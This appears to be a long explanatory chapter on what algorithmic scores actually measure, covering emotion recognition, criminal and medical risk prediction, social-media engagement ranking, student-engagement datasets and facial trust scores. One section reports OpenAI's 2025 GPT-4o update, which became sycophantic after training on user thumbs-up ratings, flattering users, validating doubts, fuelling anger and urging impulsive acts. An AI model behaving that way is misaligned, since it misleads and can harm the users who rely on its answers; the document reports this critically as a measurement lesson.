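General-purpose AI models can now name an emotion from a picture without special training. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which shows 36 photographs of the area around the eyes and offers four descriptions for each. The model averaged 90% over 100 runs, and 17,680 people averaged 71%. On a newer version of the test with 37 photographs of people of various races, the model scored 83% and people scored 62%.

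Memorization could explain part of the first result, because the test dates from 2001 and its answers may have been in the training data. The newer version of the test makes it unlikely that memorization explains all of it. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and current models may well do better.

But an answer counts as correct if it matches the test's key, whether or not it matches what the person in the photograph felt. The results therefore show that GPT-4o is better than most people at choosing the word that the test's makers consider right, and a perfect score would support the same claim.

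When Akben and colleagues also let groups vote, groups of people beat groups of GPT-4o runs, and groups that mixed the two did best. Separate runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting cannot cancel them out, whereas people's mistakes vary more. Groups of people may also have an advantage if a test's makers chose its correct answers by agreement among judges, because a vote among many people partly repeats that process.

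The same four targets apply to voices. The call-centre networks, for example, predicted how frustrated callers sounded to listeners. Nikolic and colleagues describe patients with damage to part of the right frontal lobe who no longer spontaneously put emotion into their tone of voice, although they still understand it in others. A program that scored tone alone would probably rate such a patient as calm even during a crisis.

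### Which claim each kind of evidence could support

Researchers can test whether a program detects the emotions people report by putting people in different emotional situations and comparing measurements of their faces with their own accounts. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* includes a comparison of this kind. Speakers on video calls reported the most anger in a condition meant to make them angry, the most sadness in a sad one and the most joy in a joyful one. Measurements of their faces showed no reliable difference in anger or sadness between the three conditions. Facial joy was lowest in the sad condition but did not differ reliably between the joyful and angry ones.

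Perhaps the speakers smiled politely while angry, as Fridlund's account would suggest. Talking also moves the mouth, which could have distorted the measurements. Either problem could affect a program that scores people during video interviews or meetings.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Her brows moved down | Agreement with trained coders on everyday video | Agreement on well-lit, posed photographs |
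| She looks angry | Agreement with new observers from the cultures concerned, with similar errors for every group | High average accuracy on one dataset |
| She would say she is angry | Her own ratings, collected where people will use the program | Observers' labels, however many there are |
| She is angry | Reports, behaviour and knowledge of the situation that agree, plus experiments that change the emotion | Any single measure, including her own report |

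When a program trained on AffectNet or RAF-DB labels a face "anger", there is evidence that the person looks angry, though this may not hold equally for every group. An invigilator who sees "anger" on a screen will probably conclude that the student is angry. The label "looks angry to most observers" would be more accurate, but it would make the program harder to sell.

Better evidence for the stronger claims may be possible. Barrett and colleagues suggest recording one person's face, voice, posture and bodily signals across many situations, along with the person's own ratings, and building a model for that person alone. Many weak signals might be useful in combination. Researchers would have to test the model's predictions against the person's ratings in new situations. An exam board would need extensive recordings of each student before it could use such a model.

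## What do risk scores measure, and is accurate prediction enough?

A risk score looks easier to check than an anger score because researchers can wait and see what happens. Suppose software gives each of 1,000 defendants a 30% chance of a new arrest within two years. If police arrest about 300 of them in that time, the score is accurate, at least on average. But a judge who sees "high risk" may conclude that a defendant is dangerous. That is a different claim, because the score predicts an event that officials record, while dangerousness is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way if the occasion arises.

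A person can have a disposition to do something without ever doing it. A suicidal patient whom nurses watch all day is unlikely to die by suicide this week, but she is still suicidal. The chance of an event can also change while the person's disposition stays the same. If a man moves to a street with more police, they are more likely to arrest him, but he is no more inclined to steal.

A 30% risk also describes a group of people with similar records. The score would be the same whether everyone in the group was moderately inclined to offend, or three in ten were almost certain to offend and the rest almost certain not to.

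In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) compared what eight influential systems are supposed to predict with the outcomes their developers chose. Four of the eight are below.

| System | What it is supposed to predict | Outcome the developers chose |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Pretrial risk | A new arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
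| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the user as being at high risk |
| Upstart's lending software | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

Facebook's outcome is another person's judgement, much like the observers' labels in emotion recognition.

The Allegheny tool helps call workers in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tool's developers wanted to assess the "latent risk" of maltreatment, which is closer to a disposition than to an event. But new referrals are an imperfect measure of that risk. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) notes that people can refer a family again when no harm has occurred, and that a child can suffer harm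 without a new referral. People are also more likely to re-refer poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. The developers have some evidence that the scores reflect latent risk, because children with high scores for removal from home were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, an outcome that does not depend on the welfare agency's decisions.

### What COMPAS counts

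COMPAS gives American defendants a risk score from one to ten. Its documentation, which Jacobs and Wallach quote, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition leaves out crimes that do not lead to an arrest. It includes false arrests, and it counts an arrest for a minor offence as much as one for a serious offence. The two-year period is also a poor match for bail decisions, because the judge needs to know what a defendant might do before the trial.

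Suppose 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime within two years, but one neighbourhood is more heavily policed. Police arrest half of the offenders there and a quarter of those in the other neighbourhood, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A perfect predictor of arrests would therefore rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to commit a crime. If police there also arrest 2% of the people who committed no crime, that neighbourhood's arrest rate rises to 11.6%.

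Coston and colleagues cite research that found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race. Nobody can say exactly how much this distorts COMPAS scores, because no complete record of crime exists. Some designers count only arrests that end in a conviction, which removes some false arrests but misses even more crimes than counting all arrests.

The same problem affects the dispute over whether COMPAS is fair, since both Angwin and colleagues and the developer, Northpointe, counted arrests, not offences. Guerdan and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Fogliato and colleagues, who calculate how far arrests would have to differ from offending before a conclusion about fairness no longer holds. Their calculation can show whether a conclusion depends on arrests being a nearly perfect record of crime, but it cannot correct the scores.

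### Healthcare costs as a proxy for illness

Researchers can measure the damage a proxy does if they have better data on the construct. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had such data for the American patient-selection software that predicts costs. They obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring in the top 3% for a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider the programme for those in the top 45%.

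At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and blood sugar at the same score.

Yet the software predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but the gap in illness still arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Cost therefore lacked measurement invariance as an indicator of illness.

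Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without the gap by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could achieve this increase simply by retraining the software, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

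In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
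| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it also captured less of the future spending, which matters to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. Doctors corrected little of the problem. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

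The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the gap. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. Some of that improvement is to be expected if the new label counted the same illnesses that the researchers used to test it. Still, the manufacturer changed only the label, so this kind of repair can be fairly easy.

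### Why most people flagged for suicide risk survive

Suicide is a much more clearly recorded outcome than health need, but it is rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the models flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide (sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged (specificity).

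The review estimated that about 0.7% of people in such studies die by suicide within a year. At that rate, those figures would give the following results in a group of 100,000:

| | Die by suicide | Do not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 315 | 4,965 | 5,280 |
| Not flagged | 385 | 94,335 | 94,720 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Only 315 (6%) of the 5,280 people flagged die by suicide. The share of false alarms is higher than in the example of the nurses' stress alerts because suicide is much rarer than stress. More than half of the deaths occur among people the model did not flag.

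This problem doesn't show up in studies that compare equal numbers of people who did and did not have the outcome. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 90% of the people flagged in such a sample would have the outcome. In ordinary use, the base rate can be even lower than 0.7%. One study in the review used about 3.6 million records of American mental-health patients. Sensitivity was 48% and specificity was 96%, but only 0.3% of the high-risk flags preceded a suicide within 90 days.

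A model that flags people as at risk is right about more of them where the outcome is common. Spittal and colleagues calculated results for a model that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 17% of those flagged would die by suicide within a year, and 66% would harm themselves again. In the general population, 0.1% of those flagged would die by suicide.

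Better models would help, but they would have to produce very few false positives. At a base rate of 0.7% and a sensitivity of 45%, a model would need a specificity of about 99.7% for half of its flags to be correct.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and are no better than older risk questionnaires. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient whom a hospital treats for self-harm, which is sensible where the hospital can afford it. But if a hospital can follow up only 5% of patients, choosing the flagged group in the table would reach more than eight times as many of those who later die as choosing the same number at random. In a simulation the review cites, contacting flagged patients could be cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17%. Whether 6% is too low therefore depends on what happens to the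 people flagged, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm but an unnecessary involuntary admission could do a lot.

The 4,965 "false alarms" are false only as predictions of death. Many of these people may have been suicidal and survived, perhaps because they received treatment. The number is unknown because the review counted only deaths and hospital-treated self-harm. A doctor who reads the score as a measure of suicidality could therefore wrongly assume that a flagged patient is suicidal or that an unflagged patient is not.

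### The case for prediction alone

An economist might reply that none of this matters as long as the score predicts the outcome on which a decision depends. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains the reasoning by comparing two decisions, whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought and whether to carry an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so that decision only requires knowing whether rain is likely.

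Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference as an equation:

effect of the decision on the payoff = direct effect, given the outcome + (effect of the outcome on the payoff × effect of the decision on the outcome)

The payoff of a decision is how good the result is for the person deciding. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, and its owner already knows the payoff in each kind of weather, so a good forecast is all the owner needs to decide whether to take it. A forecast based on the behaviour of frogs would do as well as an equally accurate one based on air pressure. By the same reasoning, a risk score would not need to measure a disposition or any other named property.

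Their real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good if the patient dies soon after. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on insurance claims from about 65,000 patients and tested it on about 33,000 others. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, about half did (the paper gives both 43.5% and 56%). Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest 10% would avoid about 10,500 futile operations and free $158 million a year.

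This case is very favourable to the argument because officials record deaths reliably and survival is close to what matters for the decision. Even so, the benefit is less certain than the weather example suggests. The policy would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year, almost four-fifths of all the patients it would delay. Some of those who would have died within the year might have wanted a few months with less pain.

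Later work claims large gains elsewhere. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that algorithmic bail decisions could reduce both crime in every category and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education would pay for themselves. They took this as a reason to develop and test such algorithms, but not necessarily for governments to expand their use.

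### Someone still has to choose the outcome

Guerdan and colleagues divide building a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how to use recorded data to represent the construct they care about. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that representation. Tests on new data check only the prediction step, because the data contain no direct record of the construct.

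The oracle test separates problems with the chosen outcome from errors in predicting it. Developers imagine an oracle that predicts that outcome perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A hospital that selected patients using perfect predictions of healthcare costs would still pass over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Coston and colleagues also suggest considering what people would ask an oracle if they could ask anything about the future. In child welfare, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. Developers could then list how such harm differs from a new referral, and for which families the difference is likely to be largest.

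Another check is to train a model on one outcome and test it against several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and illness. The check is less informative if the outcomes share a fault, as arrests and convictions do.

Kleinberg and colleagues could accept all this. Their equation assumes that the decision-maker knows how the payoff depends on the outcome, so the outcome cannot be chosen just for convenience. Two of the four, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, also worked on the healthcare study, which identified the choice of label as the problem. But construct validation is still needed to decide that the payoff depends on illness rather than cost, and to find a good measure of illness. The prediction argument therefore removes the need to validate the score's inputs as measures of anything, but not the need to validate its label.

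### When a decision changes what happens

Bail decisions and welfare investigations also differ from taking an umbrella because they affect the outcome being predicted. Suppose that 40% of children in a certain kind of family will suffer harm if nobody investigates, and that an investigation leads to help that reduces this to 10%. If the county has always investigated these families, its records show a risk of 10%. A model trained on those records will rate the families as fairly safe, and a call worker who follows it will leave them without help. Coston and colleagues warn of this error. The call worker needs to know the risk without an investigation, and estimating that is a causal problem.

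Predicting risk for bail has a further problem, because courts see what defendants do only if a judge releases them. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge detains 40 who behave threateningly in court and releases 60, of whom police re-arrest six. A model trained on these outcomes would estimate the risk at 10%. If half of the 40 would also have been re-arrested after release, a court that used the model to justify releasing everyone would see 26 re-arrests instead of the predicted 10. More records from the same judge would repeat the error. Researchers can sometimes correct it if they know everything that influenced the judge, or if something unrelated to the defendants, such as which judge heard the case, affected who went free.

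Acting on a model's predictions can even make them look accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a low predicted chance of survival, and the patients die for lack of it, the deaths match the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting and recommends judging models by their effects on treatment and patients' outcomes. This is close to the argument for consequential validity, but it does not depend on counting such effects as part of validity.

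Developers also can't always ignore what a model's inputs mean. Coston and colleagues note that an input need not cause the outcome directly, but a coincidental link, such as one between frogs and rain, may disappear when developers use the model elsewhere. Accuracy can then fall sharply. Wang and colleagues report that the company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a later independent study found 0.63.

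Wang and colleagues use problems of this kind to argue that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless the developer shows how it has avoided them. In the journal version (2024), they argue that predictive systems fail by their own standards, so a critic need not reject accuracy or efficiency as goals. They chose their eight cases for their impact, and some of their evidence is circumstantial, so the cases cannot show how often the problems are serious. They also leave open what should happen in the meantime. If a court drops its software, judges will still predict who is dangerous, often from the same arrest records. The work on bail suggests that judges respond to noise as if it were information, so a fair test would hold them and the software to the same standard.

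### When is prediction enough?

Accurate prediction is enough when the recorded outcome is the one that matters, it is recorded equally well for everyone, and the decision does not change it. Past cases must also resemble future ones, and people must agree on how good or bad each result would be. The main examples meet the central conditions to different degrees.

| Decision | Does the record show what matters? | Does the decision change the outcome? | What is missing from the records? |
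|---|---|---|---|
| Hip or knee replacement | Mostly, since survival largely determines the benefit | Probably little after the first month | How much patients value a few months with less pain |
| Extra care for patients | Not if the label is cost | Yes, that is its purpose | Care that patients needed but did not get |
| Bail | Only partly, since arrests stand in for crime | Yes, detention prevents most crimes outside jail | Undetected crimes, and what detained defendants would have done |
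| Suicide prevention | Yes for deaths, no for suicidality | Yes, if treatment works | Deaths that treatment prevented |

Of these decisions, surgery is the most like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For the others, a hospital or court could test the whole policy instead of the score alone. For example, a hospital could offer extra care to randomly chosen patients at every level of risk and see who benefits most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the software's users assume the neediest patients benefit most. If the trial showed that patients with high scores benefited most, the hospital could justify using the score without settling what it measures. The hospital would still need a good measure of benefit, and it would have no grounds for telling a patient with a low score that she is healthy.

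## Do clicks and watching time measure engagement or value?

The hospital in the previous section needed a good measure of how much patients benefit from extra care. Companies that rank posts and videos have a similar need, but most of what they can observe is people's behavior. They usually call this behavior engagement, a word that can mean several things.

Suppose a man watches videos of car crashes from eleven until midnight. The platform records an hour of viewing, which is behaviour. It doesn't record his attention (he may have been absorbed or half asleep), his satisfaction (how much he enjoyed the hour), or his reflective endorsement (whether he thinks, on reflection, that the hour was well spent). He may have enjoyed the videos and still wish the next morning that he had gone to bed. Attention, satisfaction and reflective endorsement are separate constructs, and viewing time is only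 a proxy for each. Researchers often use "value" for what people find worth seeing, but they don't always say whether they mean satisfaction or reflective endorsement.

### The measurement model inside a ranking formula

Twitter, now called X, published its ranking formula in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the formula in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Software predicted how likely a user was to take each of several actions on a tweet, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. Tweets with higher totals appeared higher in the feed. According to Social Media Today, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with, and 0.005 for watching half of a video.

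The total is a composite, like measures of socioeconomic status that add up income and education. Treating it as a measure of value means assuming that a reply shows 27 times as much value as a like, even if the reply is an insult, and that each action means the same thing regardless of who takes it and what else they do. Because the company never had to state these assumptions as a measurement model, it never had to defend them.

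The choice of weights can change the order of posts. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a wedding photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a rude post about a politician, the chances are 4% and 2.5%. If we ignore all other actions, the 2023 weights give the photo 0.29 points and the rude post 0.36. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) reports newer weights of 0.5 for a like and about 5 for a reply. With these, the photo gets 0.20 and the rude post 0.15, although the user's predicted behaviour is the same.

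The weights also change often. Narayanan notes that Twitter stored them outside the main code for this reason. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a commentator who reads each release of X's public code, lists five successive penalties for a predicted "not interested" response between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. A validation study of the August formula might therefore be weak evidence about the December one.

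### Value as a latent variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed estimating the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. They treated value as a binary latent variable that influences clicks, replies and other actions. They tested the approach on three days of Twitter notification data from millions of users.

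Milli, Belli and Hardt connected the latent variable to the data with an anchor, an action whose meaning they assumed. Twitter let users press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that users never pressed it on a notification they valued.

As a simplified example, suppose users value half of all notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 5% of notifications overall. They must then press it on 10% of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on 1% of the notifications they reply to. If they valued none of these, we would expect 10%, so they probably value about 90% of them.

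The full method requires three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Whatever else users do, they press the button at different rates on items they value and items they don't. If the rates were the same, the button would carry no information about value, and the equations would have no unique solution.
2. Pressing the button does not affect the other actions. If it removed a post before the user could reply, replies and button presses would never occur together, and the model would wrongly take this as evidence that replies show value.
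3. Once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether they had opened the notification says nothing more about its value. If people who pressed it without opening the notification were often just busy, the same press would mean different things in different cases.

On Twitter, the third assumption follows from the claim that nobody presses the button on something they value. That claim is doubtful, because a football fan might enjoy every notification about her team and still press the button to get fewer interruptions.

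The method also requires a correct account of how the actions depend on one another. Milli, Belli and Hardt first tried a model in which the actions were related only through value. But people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". Suppose they press it on 15% of the notifications they open. The simplified calculation would then imply that they do not value 150% of these, which is impossible. In the real data, most of the estimated probabilities of value were negative, and the researchers set them to zero.

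The second model included technical requirements, such as having to open a notification before replying. In the full model, clicking or opening a notification could also affect whether users pressed the button. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one action. In the models, this probability is 0.5 before any action is observed.

| Action | Value as the only link | Technical requirements added | Full model |
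|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in the notifications tab | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Unlike a weighted sum, the full model could also use combinations of actions. A long stay in the app suggested more value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91) than if the user was already in the app (0.64).

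These results are plausible, but they are weak evidence of validity, because the researchers revised the model after its results looked wrong and then judged the revision partly by how plausible its results were. To fit the full model, they also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They recommend comparing the estimates with what users say they value, since a reader may stay for 12 seconds because the content appals them, but they did not make this comparison.

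### Why people keep watching what they do not value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), which shares two authors with the previous section's umbrella argument, examines a case in which predicting behaviour is not enough. It compares a social media user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be pleasing the guest or making him eat more than he wants to.

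Their model divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. After each post, system 1 makes the user continue with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each post also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. If the user visits at all, then

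average posts per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The terms with q cover the posts the user wants to see. The terms with p cover the posts the user scrolls through after having had enough. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Content | p | q | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
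| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits measures the same increase, from 10 posts to 14, whether the user's benefit rises to 7 or falls to 1. In the last row, a visit would do the user more harm than good. The user foresees this and stops visiting, so engagement rises steadily and then collapses. This happens even though the platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare.

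Moreish content, which people find hard to stop consuming, is not always bad for them. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider cases where such content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to stop consuming, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

The model is a theoretical argument and cannot show how common any of these cases are. It counts only system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so it assumes an answer to whether an hour of crash videos could be worth watching. It also assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will go. If they are too optimistic, they may keep coming back to something that makes them worse off, and the platform will not see the sudden drop in use that would warn it.

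### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who completed 1,730 surveys because some took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it ("no", "indifferent" or "yes").

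The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents, or theirs towards the reader's side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
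| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that its algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than the most recent tweets overall, and for political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones. Time spent on Twitter was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted to see the political tweets the algorithm chose.

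The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers to this question. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because the simulated feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided most of this problem.

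### Are stated preferences any better?

People can be wrong about what they want, or give the answer that sounds respectable. If participants were embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, that could explain some of the −0.18. They also answered questions about roughly twenty tweets in half an hour, and may have answered carelessly as they got tired. Compared with Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, they were younger and more likely to be Democrats.

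Embarrassment probably doesn't explain everything, because participants were willing to keep attacks on their opponents in the simulated feed. More importantly, the experiment is informative even if stated preferences are wrong. If behaviour and stated preferences disagree, at least one of them is a poor measure of value, and a platform can't assume that behaviour is the better one. It can't treat the survey as the truth either, because both measures have errors. The useful next step is to find out which one better predicts something else, such as whether people are glad a month later that they used the platform.

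The survey may also have asked about the wrong unit, because ratings of single posts can miss what people think of the balance of a whole feed. For example, someone may want one angry political post a day but not ten. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged the balance of the whole feed, and they distinguished between content that attracts engagement and content that an ideal feed should prioritise.

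*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feeds should promote and used a language model to label the posts. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in the same people's engagement-based feeds. The paper concludes that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But errors in the language model's labels would also weaken the correlation, so the result is only moderate evidence for that conclusion.

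### When ChatGPT's users liked flattery

Explicit feedback can also mislead a company when it records only immediate approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

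OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

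Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. If people enjoy flattery that doesn't help them, a model that flatters them will do well in both. The counselling app had a similar problem, as its scores agreed with clinicians' ratings because both underrated the same group.

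OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers look good.

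### Scoring students' engagement from webcams

In education, "engagement" often means attention, and some developers try to measure it from students' faces and posture. Many use DAiSEE, a dataset of 9,068 ten-second webcam clips of 112 students in places such as dormitories and libraries. *ViBED-Net* (2025) calls the dataset a benchmark for detecting engagement from video.

For *DAiSEE*, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed the students as they watched one educational and one recreational video. Ten online workers rated each clip for engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The scale had no neutral option because workers in early tests had often chosen "neutral" when they were unsure. Without that option, workers had to choose a level even when they were still unsure.

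The researchers also asked psychologists to label 1,157 clips. They discarded the ratings of every worker whose chance-corrected agreement with the psychologists was below 0.5. This left a median of four of the original ten ratings per clip, and they then dropped clips with fewer than four. An algorithm combined the remaining ratings, giving more weight to workers who seemed more accurate.

The final labels matched the psychologists' labels for 70% of the clips, which is modest, especially since the researchers had used the psychologists' labels to decide which workers to keep. In another check, ten people saw 100 clips with their labels, and the majority agreed with 84 of the labels. But accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently. *CMOSE* (2023) reports that earlier studies had questioned the quality of DAiSEE's labels, and it introduces a new dataset whose labellers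 were trained by psychologists. By contrast, *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025) describes DAiSEE's labels as consistent and high-quality.

The dataset also contains very few disengaged students:

| Engagement | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 61 | 0.7% |
| Low | 459 | 5.1% |
| High | 4,477 | 49.4% |
| Very high | 4,071 | 44.9% |

Gupta and colleagues report that their best model classified students as engaged or disengaged with 94.6% accuracy. But labelling every student engaged would be right about 94.3% of the time, so the model may hardly detect disengagement. When the task was to distinguish all four levels of engagement, the best model was right 57.9% of the time, compared with about 49% for labelling every student "high".

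Commercial software may not do better. When the researchers ran a product called Affdex on their videos, it gave a full engagement score to one student the psychologists considered disengaged and a zero to another they considered engaged. These two examples do not show how often the product is wrong.

Even perfect agreement with the psychologists would show only that a model can identify students who look engaged. A student may stare at the screen while thinking about something else, or look away to take notes. Some clips come from the recreational video, so a "very high" engagement label may have nothing to do with studying.

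DAiSEE's labels therefore cannot show whether engagement scores relate to learning. Researchers could test students before and after a lesson and check whether the scores predict learning, after accounting for what students already knew. They could also check whether low scores predict dropout, since Gupta and colleagues cite dropout rates of 91 to 93% in large online courses as a reason to measure engagement. They would need to repeat the study after teachers began to use the scores, because students can quickly learn to look at the camera.

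## Can software measure trustworthiness?

Suppose a woman wants to rent out her spare room, and a rental website gives every applicant a "trust score" based on their profile photo. She wants to know who will pay the rent and look after the room, but the score may only predict whose face strangers would find trustworthy. She also has to decide whether to rely on the software itself. People use "trustworthy" in all three senses, but each needs different evidence.

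| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The applicant will keep faith | What applicants did when they could have gained by cheating |
| The applicant looks trustworthy | Ratings by new observers who see the same photo |
| The software deserves reliance | How often it is right, for whom, and what happens when it is wrong |

### How software learns to judge faces

Software that rates faces usually learns from observers' impressions, as the personality and emotion models in earlier sections did. *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe using machine learning* (Safra, Chevallier and colleagues, 2020) started with computer-generated faces that psychologists had designed to look more or less trustworthy, using a statistical model of people's ratings. One program measured facial movements, such as those involved in smiling, and another learned to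 predict from these measurements how trustworthy each face was designed to look.

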